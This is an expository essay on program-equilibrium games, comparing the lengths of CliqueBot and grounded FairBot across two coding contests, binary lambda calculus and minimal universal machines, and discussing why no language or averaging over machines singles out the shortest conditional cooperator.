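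King asked for a line of JavaScript of at most 240 characters. His rules are in Manifold's *Which &lt;=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* The tournament wrapped each line in a function that supplied seven values under one-letter names:

| Name | Value |
|---|---|
| `d`, `m` | the opponent's entry number and the program's own |
| `c`, `s` | the opponent's source code and the program's own |
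| `f` | a function that runs any source code given to it |
| `h`, `i` | the history of the match, from the program's side and from the opponent's |

The line had to set `r` to 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. Each program played matches of 1 to 100 games against every entry, including itself, and had one second per move.

### The programs and their lengths

The programs below are illustrations and not contest entries. In King's JavaScript, CliqueBot takes six characters:

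```
r=c==s
```

The double equals sign compares the two source codes, and the wrapper converts the answer, true or false, to 1 or 0. Grounded FairBot takes 38:

```
r=.1>Math.random()||f(c,m,d,s,c,f,i,h)
```

The part before `||` sets the program's chance of cooperating outright, here 0.1. The function `f` takes the code to run, followed by the seven values to pass to it. These values must be correct from the opponent's point of view, so each pair is swapped, and the opponent receives our source as `c` and its own as `s`.

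The swap is easy to get wrong because `f` fills in missing values with the caller's own. Writing just `f(c)` saves 14 characters, but the opponent then reads its own source instead of the caller's. A 13-character program, `r=20>c.length`, exploits this mistake by cooperating only with programs shorter than 20 characters. When the faulty version runs it, the program reads its own short source and cooperates, but in the real game it reads the faulty version's 24 characters and defects.

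In Scheme, CliqueBot has to rebuild its own text:

```
(lambda(x)((lambda(q)(if(equal? `(lambda(x)(,q ',q))x)'C 'D))
          '(lambda(q)(if(equal? `(lambda(x)(,q ',q))x)'C 'D))))
```

The inner function appears twice, once as code and once, after a quotation mark, as data. The code receives the data under the name `q` and inserts it twice into an outline of the whole program. This reproduces the program's own text, which it then compares with the opponent's, `x`. The total is 114 characters, without the line break and indentation. Grounded FairBot needs the same machinery, because it has to tell the opponent whom it is playing:

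```
(lambda(x)((lambda(q)(if(> .1(random))'C((eval x)`(lambda(x)(,q ',q)))))
          '(lambda(q)(if(> .1(random))'C((eval x)`(lambda(x)(,q ',q)))))))
```

This takes 136 characters. FairBot is much longer in either language because neither contest supplied a proof checker. A proof checker would hardly fit within King's 240-character limit. A commenter on Mennen's contest doubted that proof search was practical there, because each program would have to prove theorems about the other's theorem prover.

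### How free commands change the order

The Scheme CliqueBot is 19 times as long as the JavaScript one, mostly because King supplied the program's own source and Mennen didn't. Mennen considered supplying it. Some contestants thought the quine requirement added pointless complexity, but another objected that the change would not be neutral, because a program that receives its own source can easily check whether someone has altered it, whereas an opponent can alter a quine without easy detection. Mennen kept the rule. If he had changed it, CliqueBot would have needed only 34 characters:

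```
(lambda(s x)(if(equal? s x)'C 'D))
```

Grounded FairBot would have shrunk to 46, so CliqueBot would still have been shorter.

To reverse the order, the interface has to help grounded FairBot instead. Suppose King had replaced `s` and `f` with a single command, `o()`, that runs the opponent against the current program and returns its move. Grounded FairBot would then be `r=.1>Math.random()||o()`, which has 23 characters. CliqueBot would have to recover its own source, which JavaScript makes fairly easy because a function can be converted to text:

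```
(d=_=>r=c==`(d=${d})()`)()
```

This has 26 characters, so grounded FairBot is now shorter.

| | Scheme, Mennen's rules | Scheme with own source supplied | JavaScript, King's rules | JavaScript with `o()` instead of `s` and `f` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 114 | 34 | 6 | 26 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 136 | 46 | 38 | 23 |

`o()` is a natural command in a contest about programs that read each other. The gaps in the table, at most 32 characters (256 bits), are also far too small for the invariance theorem to guarantee that any of these rankings hold on another reference machine.

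If the designers asked for slightly less than a conditional cooperator, Mennen's decision about the extra input would itself have changed the winner. His announcement included a sample entry that cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates. The idea fits into 35 characters:

```
(lambda(x)((eval x)'(lambda(y)'C)))
```

It cooperates with its own copy and defects against DefectBot, but an opponent that cooperates only with unconditional cooperators can exploit it. It needs no quine because its code never refers to itself. Under Mennen's rules, it is less than a third as long as CliqueBot. If each program also received its own source as an input, this one would grow to 41 characters because it would have to pass the opponent that input too, and CliqueBot would be shorter, at 34.

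A built-in command may also be less useful than it looks. Programs could detect that King's `f` was running them, and some entrants exploited this. One entry shut down the whole tournament when it detected a simulation, which got the program simulating it disqualified. The winner used part of its 240 characters for a replacement for `f` that programs couldn't detect in the same way.

For a second contest, Manifold listed a different interface, with a limit of 300 characters. Contestants had to submit a whole function and name its inputs themselves. In the style of the organiser's example, CliqueBot becomes `async function(a,b){return a==b}`, which has 32 characters. So the shortest CliqueBot changed even though the organiser and the language stayed the same. The new interface also included a command for simulating the opponent, but one contestant reported that the command regularly timed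 out even on simple programs.

### Ties, spaces and word order

Suppose two designers enter King's contest and each looks for the shortest CliqueBot. One submits `r=c==s` and the other `r=s==c`. The programs are equally long and make the same comparison, but their texts differ, so they defect against each other. If each designer picks one of the two at random, they match half the time and each gets an average payoff of 2.

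An alphabetical tie-break would select `r=c==s`, but the designers would then have to share a second convention, and the result would depend on the letters King happened to choose. If he had called the program's own source `a` and the opponent's `b`, the same tie-break would have put the program's own source first.

Other six-character lines come close to being conditional cooperators. The line `r=d==m` compares entry numbers, so it cooperates when an entry plays itself. If two designers both submit it, their entries have different numbers and defect against each other. The line `r=c>=s` cooperates with any program that is identical to it or comes after it in alphabetical order. It defects against `r=0`, which always defects, but `{r=0}` does the same thing and can exploit the line because `{` comes after `r` in the computer's character order.

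Scheme has many more ties. The names `x` and `q` in the CliqueBot above could be any two different letters, so lower-case letters alone give 650 equally short programs. If each designer chooses one of these at random, each has an expected payoff of about 1.003. Racket, the version of Scheme that Mennen used, also accepts the Greek letter λ in place of the word `lambda`, which occurs five times in CliqueBot. A designer who knows the abbreviation can cut the program to 89 characters, but it will no longer match the program of a designer who doesn't. The abbreviation saves 25 characters, which is more than the 22-character difference between CliqueBot and grounded FairBot.

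In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives two examples of small differences that stop programs from matching. One designer might type an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". Either difference would prevent cooperation in King's contest, because the programs compare raw text. Mennen's interface gives a Scheme program its opponent as a nested list, after the language has discarded spaces and comments. Two Scheme CliqueBots that differ only in spacing therefore cooperate, but reordered conditions or renamed variables still prevent cooperation.

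Some contestants looked for a shared piece of text instead of a complete match. One of King's entries was:

```
r = c.includes("r = 1") ? 1 : 0;
```

This entry cooperates with any program whose text contains `r = 1`, spaces included. It passes its own test because the phrase appears in its code. The test rejects the unconditional cooperator `r=1`, which lacks the two spaces, but accepts a defector that has the phrase in a comment. The winning program is otherwise tightly compressed, but it ends with `r = 1` and keeps both spaces. Judging from their code, the winner defected against this entry while the entry cooperated, whether or not the winner's author intended this. Filan, who also entered the contest, recalls that many contestants searched for reassuring phrases, and says that the approach doesn't quite make sense on reflection but could beat doing nothing.

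### The shared template of 2013

One of Mennen's contestants tried to solve the matching problem by posting a CliqueBot template in the discussion and inviting others to use it. The template recognized any program built on the same pattern and left a slot for each player's own code for dealing with outsiders, so players could cooperate with each other without agreeing on everything. He called the template a Schelling point, or focal point.

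The author had to replace the first version because it had so many bugs. Another contestant then pointed out that the template began by reading the clock, although the matching never used the time. The author explained that he wanted a program to have its exact start time. He measured the delay that the clock reading was meant to account for and found it insignificant, but kept the clause because the code was already public.

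The critic was right on grounds of simplicity, since the template is shorter without the clause. But a player choosing between the two versions had to guess which one others would copy, and publication had given the longer one an advantage. The critic also observed that if he could persuade people to adopt his variant, it would gain from mutual cooperation instead.

Mennen ended the dispute by ruling that copying code from another contestant broke the limit of one submission per person. Under that rule, CliqueBot would always have defected in his contest, just like DefectBot, because no other entry would have been a copy of it and entries did not play against themselves.

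### What the contestants wrote

Mennen received 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's source code and chose their moves at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than cooperate. Each pair of programs played only once, so luck mattered a lot. Three entries that behaved identically scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The three random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh, and a program that in practice always defected came second.

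King received 62 submissions, and 42 survived to the final tournament. He rejected eight before it began, most of them for changing global variables. In JavaScript, a programmer who leaves out the word `let` saves four characters and creates a global variable, so the length limit probably encouraged this. Twelve more failed during play, eight of them with syntax errors. One of the twelve was meant to cooperate only with opponents that would cooperate with `r=1` and defect against `r=0`, but it declared `r` a second time, which JavaScript doesn't allow.

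The winner scored about 85 points, just above the 84 that each program would have earned if all 42 had always cooperated. It simulated the opponent's next move, and then the opponent's next two moves if the winner defected twice in a row. If the opponent would cooperate now but retaliate against both defections, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it ran them as if the opponent were facing tit for tat. Plain tit for tat scored about 66 and came tenth, DefectBot scored 57, and the unconditional cooperator came last with 42.

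These scores come from repeated games, so we can learn little from them about the one-shot problem. A program in King's contest could base its cooperation on the opponent's past moves without reading any code. A one-shot game has no past moves, so tit for tat cooperates with everyone.

The contests also rewarded things other than good cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* says that such tournaments usually reward rank, although paying in proportion to points would be more principled. When only rank counts, a player gains by lowering a rival's score. King let each person submit three entries and bet on the result. Filan realized afterwards that the best plan was to enter helpers that cooperated only with the program he was betting on. According to the winner's analysis, programs that favoured particular entry numbers accounted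 for most of the differences among the top few, though not for their order.

Short programs had no special status either. One of King's entries cooperated only with programs of more than 15 characters, so it would have defected against `r=c==s`. Two entries that always defected scored 57 and 61. The difference is partly due to an idle timer in the higher-scoring one, which made it long enough for King's length-checking entry to cooperate with it.

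What contests can show is the code that people wrote under one interface, and that may be far from the shortest possible. King's own tit for tat has 43 characters:

```
r = h.length === 0 ? 1 : h[h.length - 1].o;
```

The winner had to fit tit for tat inside a larger program and got it down to 20:

```
r=h.at(-1);r=!r||r.o
```

But 16 are enough (again an illustration):

```
r=h.at(-1)?.o??1
```

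So even an author who faced a strict limit and won the contest wrote a program at least four characters longer than necessary. The 16-character version also comes without a proof that it is the shortest possible, and such proofs are usually infeasible for longer programs.

Language models have since written programs for similar games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs for a ten-game Prisoner's Dilemma and revise them over ten rounds, with access to the opponent's previous code. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, and they became steadily simpler as variants of tit for tat replaced code analysis. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the programs grew more complex over most of the rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured complexity by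 counting branches, operators and operands, not characters, and they caution that writing about these strategies in the models' training data may have influenced the results. Like King's contestants, the models could use the history of play, so they had little need for a program that cooperates based on source code alone.

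## Choosing the smallest universal language

The lengths of CliqueBot and grounded FairBot in the two tournaments depended largely on which commands the organisers happened to supply. A language with almost no commands would leave less room for such arbitrary choices. If one universal language were smaller than all the others, two designers could measure length in it without agreeing on anything else. Several people have built very small universal languages, but these are small by different measures.

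### Binary lambda calculus

Lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church conceived around 1928, has no numbers, text or commands, only functions that take other functions as input. In 2004 John Tromp turned it into a language whose programs are strings of bits. Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, builds every program, or term, from three kinds of part:

| Part | Meaning | Code |
|---|---|---|
| λM | a function with body M | 00, then the code of M |
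| M N | the function M applied to N | 01, then the codes of M and N |
| *i* | the input of the *i*-th enclosing λ, counting outwards | *i* ones, then a 0 |

So λλ2 takes two inputs and returns the first, while λλ1 returns the second. Tromp uses these two functions as the bits 0 and 1. A text is a nested list in which each bit forms a pair with the rest of the text. If we apply such a list to λλ2, we get its first bit, and if we apply it to λλ1, we get everything after the first bit. The term λ 1 (λλ2) therefore returns the first bit of whatever text it receives. Its code has 13 bits:

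```
λ     apply   1     λ     λ     2
00    01      10    00    00    110
```

Tromp's self-interpreter, a program that runs other programs in the same language, takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes. It reads the code of a term from the start of its input and applies that term to the rest. His quine takes 132 bits, and his program that generates the prime numbers takes 167 bits, slightly less than a famously short Haskell version of 23 bytes, or 184 bits.

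Numbering the variables instead of naming them also removes one source of ties. The Scheme CliqueBot had 650 equally short versions that differed only in the names of its two variables.

### The cooperators in bits

Tromp didn't design his language for program games, so the constructions that follow are illustrations. A program must return one of two moves, and the natural choice is to represent them with the bits 0 and 1. If 0 means cooperate, the program that always cooperates is λλλ2, which is 9 bits long, and DefectBot is λλλ1, which is 8 bits long. The two lengths swap if 1 means cooperate instead.

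CliqueBot also needs its own text and a way to compare two lists. Tromp's quine suggests how to supply the text. It consists of a 66-bit term followed by a second copy of the same 66 bits. The first copy runs and receives the second as data, and because the term prints its data twice, the output is the whole program. Call this doubling term Q, and let E be a term of *e* bits that tests whether two lists are equal. The code of CliqueBot is then

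```
λλ E (Q 2) 1
```

followed by a copy of itself as data. Here 2 is the data and 1 is the opponent's text. The term takes 81 + *e* bits, so the submission takes 162 + 2*e*. Tromp does not publish a size for E, so this bound stops short of a number. It does show that self-reference makes the designer pay for every bit of the comparison twice. The program must also receive the opponent's text with its end marked, which Tromp's language allows. Otherwise CliqueBot couldn't tell its copy from a longer text that starts the same way.

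Grounded FairBot fits the same frame if we replace E with Tromp's self-interpreter and swap the inputs, so that it runs the opponent on the program's own text. This takes 2 × (81 + 232) = 626 bits, but the resulting program always copies its opponent's move. Grounded FairBot must also cooperate outright with probability ε, which is impossible in pure lambda calculus because the same program always gives the same result. An organiser would have to give each program random bits. CliqueBot is the shorter of the two in this frame if the equality test takes at most 232 bits.

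A minimal language therefore still needs an interface, and the interface can decide the ranking. If the interface supplied an interpreter, grounded FairBot would no longer need to include one. An organiser could also pass the opponent as a function instead of a text. Grounded FairBot would then be very short, since running a function is lambda calculus's only built-in operation, and CliqueBot would be impossible, because a term cannot inspect how a function was written. As in King's contest, the comparison can be written in either order, which here leaves a tie between `E (Q 2) 1` and `E 1 (Q 2)`.

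### Smallest by which count?

Gregory Chaitin looked for a minimal machine long before Tromp. OEIS, an encyclopedia of number sequences, quotes a 1987 paper in which he wrote that program size should be counted in bits, but that "no obvious natural choice is at hand" for a binary computer as simple as Turing's. He settled on LISP, the family of languages to which Scheme belongs. *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1994) describes a universal machine written in his own version of LISP, on which constants that theorists usually leave unspecified have definite values. He proved that *N* bits of axioms cannot identify any specific object more complex than *N* + *c*, and on this machine *c* is 735 bits. LISP was one choice among many, and Chaitin also wrote a survey of eight theories of program size, each based on a different programming model.

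Others looked for the smallest Turing machine. A Turing machine moves along a tape, and a table tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given its current state and the symbol under its head. The usual measure of size is the number of states and the number of symbols. Yurii Rogozhin found universal machines with 2 states and 18 symbols and with 4 states and 6 symbols. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later found others, including one with 6 states and 4 symbols and one with 15 states and 2 symbols. To compare them in bits, we can use the encoding in Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, which writes out the table entry by entry, and extend it to machines with more than two symbols:

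| States | Symbols | States × symbols | Bits in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 288 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 168 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 144 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 180 |

The first machine has the fewest states and the last has the fewest symbols. The middle two have the same product of states and symbols, but the 6-state machine's table takes fewer bits. Stephen Wolfram's machine with 2 states and 3 symbols has a product of 6 and a table of 30 bits, but Alex Smith's 2007 proof that it is universal requires a tape that starts with an infinite pattern instead of blanks.

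Three of these tables are also shorter than Tromp's self-interpreter, which is 232 bits long. But a language with a small interpreter can still need long programs. Tromp compares how many bits lambda terms and Turing machines need to produce a result larger than certain landmark numbers. To pass Graham's number, an enormous integer, the best known lambda term takes 49 bits and the smallest known Turing machine takes 168. For Loader's number, which is larger still, the figures are 1,850 and 24,360 bits. Tromp attributes the difference partly to how hard Turing machines are to program.

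In a third tradition, the smallest language is the one with the fewest basic functions. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds everything from two functions, S and K. A single function is also enough, such as one that applies its input to S and then applies the result to K. But that function takes 38 bits in Tromp's code, while S and K together take 30.

Even people who agree on lambda calculus can measure a program's length differently. BusyBeaverWiki's *De Bruijn index* describes a measure in which each λ and each variable counts as one symbol and applications aren't counted. By that measure λ1111 is shorter than λλλλλλ1, with 5 symbols to 7, but in Tromp's code it is longer, with 16 bits to 14. Tromp's variant that reads bytes instead of bits needs a longer self-interpreter, of 355 bits. Similarly, *Combinator Golf* points out that Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism become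 one in the notation of geometric algebra.

Choosing the language with the shortest self-interpreter doesn't single out any particular language, because a short self-interpreter is easy to arrange. For example, we can modify binary lambda calculus by adding two rules. If a program starts with 1, the new machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as Tromp's machine would. If it starts with 0, the machine drops the 0 and applies these same rules to what remains. The single bit 0 is then a self-interpreter, since any program placed after it runs exactly as it would alone. Every old program becomes one bit longer but otherwise works as before. We could do the same to JavaScript or Scheme.

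Tromp faces this problem in his search for the largest number that 64 bits can represent, because a critic can always invent a language in which the one-bit program 0 means an even larger number. He calls that cheating, and concedes that we can't formalize what counts as cheating, only recognize it afterwards.

Soklakov considers only families of machines in which any increase in a machine's complexity shortens its programs by the same amount, so the total for machine and program stays the same when we switch machines. This restriction would block some attempts to make a program look simple by designing a language around it. For example, a language built around a one-bit CliqueBot would gain nothing, because the bits saved in the program would be added to the description of the language. But the restriction requires a measure of each machine's complexity, and Soklakov measures it on a reference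 machine fixed in advance.

### Old machines and natural machines

In a passage that Tromp quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends Turing machines as "so ancient and fixed" that nobody can suspect researchers of adjusting them to get the results they wanted. Age is a better test than smallness, because a new language built to favour CliqueBot would fail it however few bits it used.

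Tromp replies that lambda calculus is slightly older and requires fewer choices, since there is no tape alphabet, number of tapes or rule for when the head must move to settle. That is true of the calculus itself, but binary lambda calculus dates only from 2004. Tromp chose its codes for λ, application and variables, and chose λλ2 to stand for 0. There is no reason to think he made these choices to favour any cooperator, but program length depends on them.

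"Natural" may also mean no more than familiar. Bédard recalls that Turing justified his machine by arguing that it could do whatever a human computer could do by following a fixed procedure. The model resembles a clerk with paper because Turing was thinking about clerks, while Church was designing a system of logic. If computing had begun with some other activity, other operations would probably look basic to us.

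This is a serious objection for anyone who wants simplicity to guide prediction. Tom Sterkenburg goes further, arguing in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the theory doesn't justify preferring simple hypotheses at all. He restates it in Bayesian terms and concludes that its supposed preference for simplicity is an assumption about computability, which is the theory's real contribution.

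The two designers need much less, since a familiar machine would serve as a focal point just as well as a natural one would. But different people are familiar with different machines. One designer may have learned computability from Turing machines and the other from lambda calculus. Both models are old, well studied and arguably natural, and the literature shows no sign of converging on either. Zenil-Chavez (2008), in *Complexity of (Universal) Turing Machines*, notes that others had appealed to the naturalness of a language to fix program length, but he prefers to look for naturalness in the agreement between many models.

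### Finding the shortest program in a fixed language

Even if the designers settle on a language, perhaps binary lambda calculus with an agreed interface, they still have to find the shortest conditional cooperator in that language, and there is no general method for telling whether a program is one.

Rice's theorem usually settles questions of this kind. It says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function that a program computes. But being a conditional cooperator depends on a program's text as well as its function, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. A separate argument does the job (an illustration, not a published result). Take any program *m* that needs no input, and write a program *r* that works as follows:

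1. If the opponent's text equals *r*'s own, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run *m* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters.
3. Cooperate if *m* halts in that time, and defect if it doesn't.

If *m* never halts, *r* behaves like CliqueBot. If *m* halts after a thousand steps, *r* cooperates with every opponent whose text has at least a thousand characters, including a DefectBot padded with comments. So *r* is a conditional cooperator exactly when *m* runs forever. An algorithm that could recognize conditional cooperators would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The argument works even though *r* always halts.

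The designers could still hope to prove that a particular program is the shortest, and people often cite a theorem of Chaitin's on this point. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin (2003) calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. He shows that if an *N*-bit program can list all the theorems of a formal theory, then that theory cannot prove that any program longer than *N* + *c* bits is elegant, where *c* is a constant.

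To see why, suppose that a theory of *N* bits could prove that some program longer than *N* + *c* bits is elegant. Then we could write a program that lists the theorems until it finds one that proves such a program elegant, runs that program, and returns its output. The search routine takes *c* bits and the theory takes *N*, so the new program has *N* + *c* bits. It produces the same output as a longer program that the theory proved elegant, which is a contradiction if the theory proves only true statements. Only finitely many programs have *N* + *c* bits or fewer, so the theory can prove only finitely many programs elegant.

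Chaitin wrote out the search program in LISP, so we know how long it is. In the course version of *The Limits of Mathematics* it is 410 characters longer than the formal theory it contains, and in the tutorial version it is 419 characters longer. The third version and the alternative version use a more compact notation for LISP, and in those the program is 163 and 187 characters longer, respectively.

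The theorem does not prevent the designers from proving that a short cooperator is minimal. Even in the version with the smallest constant, the limit is 163 characters plus the size of the theory. The Scheme CliqueBot has 114 characters, and although its dialect differs from Chaitin's, a cooperator of that size is below the limit. Chaitin's theorem also concerns programs with a given output, whereas the designers want the shortest program with a given property.

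Proving that a cooperator is the shortest is hard because of the number of shorter programs. Each one has to be ruled out, which means understanding what it does. This can be done by hand for very short lengths. Suppose each submission is a single term in binary lambda calculus with no attached data, and 0 means cooperate. The language has only six complete terms of 9 bits or fewer. Two are DefectBot and the unconditional cooperator. The other four, λ1, λλ1, λλ2 and λ11, don't return a move when they receive an opponent's text. So no conditional cooperator of this kind has fewer than 10 bits.

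Computers can go further. Researchers who study the busy beaver problem for lambda calculus look for the largest result that any halting term of a given length can produce, so they have to find out which terms of that length halt. According to OEIS's *A333958*, 11,109,379 terms of 36 bits halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* gives values for every length up to 41 bits and only lower bounds for most lengths listed beyond that. It also lists a 74-bit "cryptid", the researchers' name for a program whose halting depends on a very hard mathematical problem. Checking cooperators would be harder at every length, because researchers would have to understand how each term responds to every possible opponent instead of how it behaves in a single run.

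A search to 41 bits would already find some programs that look like cooperators. The term

```
λ 1 (λλ1) (λλ1) (λλ1) (λλ2)
```

returns the fourth bit of the opponent's text and takes 37 bits. Its own fourth bit is 1. If 1 means cooperate, it cooperates with its copy and defects against DefectBot, which is then λλλ2 and has 0 in that place. Like the program that checks for an "a", it passes the weak test without being a conditional cooperator. If 0 means cooperate, the same trick has to use the seventh bit and takes 61 bits.

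The CliqueBot described earlier is more than 162 bits long. Tromp puts the number of terms of at most 52 bits at 513 billion, and the OEIS counts grow by a factor of almost 1.9 from 35 to 36 bits. At that rate, there would be more than 10^40 terms to check below 162 bits. A cleverly written cooperator might be much shorter, but if it is longer than about 50 bits, nobody will prove it minimal by checking every shorter term.

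In practice the designers would have to use the shortest cooperator found so far, but such records get broken. Tromp's 2026 paper gives 1,850 bits for the shortest known lambda term that exceeds Loader's number, and BusyBeaverWiki now lists one of 1,797 bits. If someone found a shorter CliqueBot between two designers' submissions, each designer could submit the shortest one known at the time, and the two programs would defect against each other.

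## Averaging over many machines

If there is no strong reason to choose one language as the reference machine, the designers could measure simplicity on many machines and take an average. A program would then count as simple if it was short on most machines, and a few peculiar languages couldn't change the result. Markus Müller tried this for all universal machines and found that the average he needed doesn't exist. Other researchers have run trillions of very small machines and found that their outputs rank short strings in similar orders. This agreement covers only very short strings, and the experiments did not involve programs that read other programs.

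### A random walk among machines

It is easier to average probabilities than lengths. Suppose we toss a coin for each bit of a program and give the result to a machine U. The chance that U prints the string s is the algorithmic probability of s:

P_U(s) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = s.

If a string s has a short program on machine U, its probability P_U(s) is high, because coin tosses produce a given short program more often than a given long one. Müller wanted to average P_U(s) over all universal machines, which required a weight for each machine. Contrived machines, such as his machine with a million coin tosses built in, should get very little weight.

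His idea was that contrived machines are hard to imitate. In his definition, machine C emulates machine D via the text x if C(xy) = D(y) for every text y, so x is an interpreter for D that runs on C. We can build up x one bit at a time. Once C has read a 0, it behaves as a new machine whose output on the rest of the program, y, is C(0y). Reading a 1 gives another machine in the same way. If C is universal, at least one of these two machines is universal too.

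This defines a random walk that can start at any universal machine. If both bits lead to universal machines, the walk moves to either one with equal probability, and if only one does, it follows that one. The walk is a Markov chain, which means the chances for the next move depend only on the current machine. In some Markov chains, the share of time the walk spends at each place approaches a fixed value wherever it started. These shares form the stationary distribution, and Müller hoped to use them as weights.

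A small example, adapted from Müller's million-bit machine but not in his paper, shows why this looked promising. Let B be an ordinary language and N a language built around CliqueBot. On N, the program 0 prints CliqueBot's text, longer programs that start with 0 do nothing, and 1y does whatever y does on B. From N the walk always moves to B, because a 0 leads to a machine that can print only one text. To get from B to N, the walk has to find an interpreter for N by chance. If that takes a thousand bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−1000). If these were the only two machines, moves in the two directions would have to balance in the long run, and N would get about 2^(−1000) of the weight.

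The walk would also treat ordinary languages fairly. If Scheme and JavaScript each need 10,000 bits to emulate the other, moves in the two directions balance when the languages have equal weights. As we saw, a fixed limit on interpreter length can't do this.

### Why the walk never settles

Unfortunately, the set of all universal machines includes some that the walk may never escape. Müller constructs a machine M₁ that cuts its program into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. If M₁ finds a block of all zeros, it runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. Otherwise it prints a one for each complete block. M₂ is the machine that M₁ becomes after reading a first block that isn't all zeros, M₃ is what M₂ becomes after a second such block, and so on without end.

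Each machine in the chain is universal, since a block of zeros gives access to an ordinary machine. They all differ, because M₁ prints nothing on an empty program, M₂ prints 1, M₃ prints 11, and so on. From the *i*-th machine, the walk leaves the chain only if the next *i* bits are all zeros, which has probability 2^(−i). Leaving gets harder as the blocks get longer, and the probability of never leaving is

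(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… = 0.2887…

After four blocks the product is down to 0.308, and it never falls below 0.2887. So a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 28.87% chance of following the chain forever. Every universal machine can emulate M₁, so a walk that starts elsewhere can also reach M₁ and never return to its starting machine. The walk therefore visits each machine only a finite number of times, and the share of time it spends there tends to zero. Weights that are all zero can't define an average. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, since each machine in the chain mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

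Some smaller sets of machines have a stationary distribution, and Müller constructs one using a reset word. He picks a word, such as 11, and a universal machine U that can emulate every other machine via texts that don't contain the word. He then modifies every machine so that whenever 11 appears in its program, it restarts and runs the rest as U would. From any universal machine in the set, the next two bits are 11 with probability at least 1/4. The walk therefore keeps returning to the modified U, which ends up with at least a quarter of the total weight.

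But we chose U, and that choice can determine the result. In Müller's construction, a string's probability is the share of time the walk spends at machines that print the string when given an empty program. If we choose a U that prints CliqueBot's text when given an empty program (an illustration, not a published example), the average gives that text a probability of at least 1/4. A U that prints FairBot's text instead would give FairBot's text the same minimum probability.

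Müller also proves a bound that holds for every set with a stationary distribution. If machine D can emulate machine C using *k* extra bits, then D has at most 2^*k* times the weight of C. The language N emulates B using one extra bit, so in a set that contains both, the bound allows N up to twice the weight of B. The bound doesn't guarantee that contrived machines get little weight.

### Renaming

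Müller has a second proof that the full set has no stationary distribution, and it applies to many other sets too. It uses renamings, which are computable one-to-one relabellings of strings. Applying a renaming to everything a machine prints gives a new machine. For example, if the renaming swaps 0s and 1s, the new machine prints 1101 where the old one printed 0010. If C emulates D via x, then the renamed C emulates the renamed D via the same x, so renaming leaves the pattern of emulation unchanged.

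The weights depend only on how the machines emulate one another. Suppose a set of machines has a stationary distribution and is closed under some renaming of strings and its inverse, so that it contains the renamed version of each of its machines. Then each machine has the same weight as its renamed version, and each string has the same probability as its new name (Müller's Theorem 4.6). For example, if the set is closed under swapping zeros and ones, 0010 and 1101 are equally probable.

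If the set is closed under enough renamings to turn any string into infinitely many others, it has no stationary distribution (Theorem 4.7). Such a distribution would give all of these strings the same probability, which would have to be zero because the total can't exceed 1. Every string would then have probability zero, which is impossible. The set of all universal machines is closed under every renaming, so it has no stationary distribution.

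By Theorem 4.8, the mathematics of the walk does not make any one of the smaller sets the natural choice. If a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set we get by renaming the outputs of all its machines, and each renamed machine keeps the weight of the original. For some renamings this is a different set, and nothing about the walk favours one over the other.

The theorems have a direct consequence for the designers, though this application is an illustration and not a published result. Fix the language of a contest, and let a and b be the texts of CliqueBot and grounded FairBot in it. Take the renaming that swaps a and b and leaves all other texts alone. If the set of machines is closed under this renaming, a and b have the same probability, and the average can't rank one above the other. If it isn't, applying the renaming to every machine gives a second set in which the probabilities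 of a and b are swapped. So whenever one set ranks CliqueBot above grounded FairBot, another set with an equally good stationary distribution ranks them the other way round. The same argument works for any two texts.

Here the machines print the program texts as outputs. When we measure a program's length, its text is an input, and Müller points out that relabelling inputs generally disrupts the pattern of emulation, so his theorems don't extend directly to program length. We have already seen a simpler construction for length, in which a language swaps the names 0 and q so that the conditional cooperator q becomes one bit long.

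### Should only simple renamings count?

Müller draws a broader conclusion than his theorems support. He thinks that every attempt to remove the constants from Kolmogorov complexity must fail because it will face the problem of renaming. His example is a box of gas. To measure the complexity of its exact state, we have to encode the state as a string, and we could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, in any of several number formats. Any two such encodings differ by a renaming, and there is no physical reason to prefer one. Müller (2019) repeats in *Law without law* that averaging over machines can't work as a matter of principle, and relates this to Goodman's riddle about "grue".

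The theorems cover only weights derived from emulation. Müller states the wider claim as an opinion, and it is persuasive for any method that treats all encodings alike. A method that favours one encoding for a reason such as its age or popularity breaks the symmetry his argument depends on.

A defender of averaging could also reply that only simple renamings should count, such as exchanging zeros and ones. The swap of a and b, which exchanges the names of CliqueBot and grounded FairBot, is a strange convention because anyone describing it has to write out both programs in full.

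This reply has some force, but a single simple renaming is enough to prevent a stationary distribution. List all strings in order of length and number them from 0. Move each even-numbered string up two places and each odd-numbered string down two, except number 1, which moves to 0. In JavaScript the rule takes 17 characters:

```
n%2?n>1?n-2:0:n+2
```

If we apply this renaming again and again, every string turns into infinitely many others. By Theorem 4.7, no set of machines closed under this renaming and its inverse has a stationary distribution. (The example is an illustration.)

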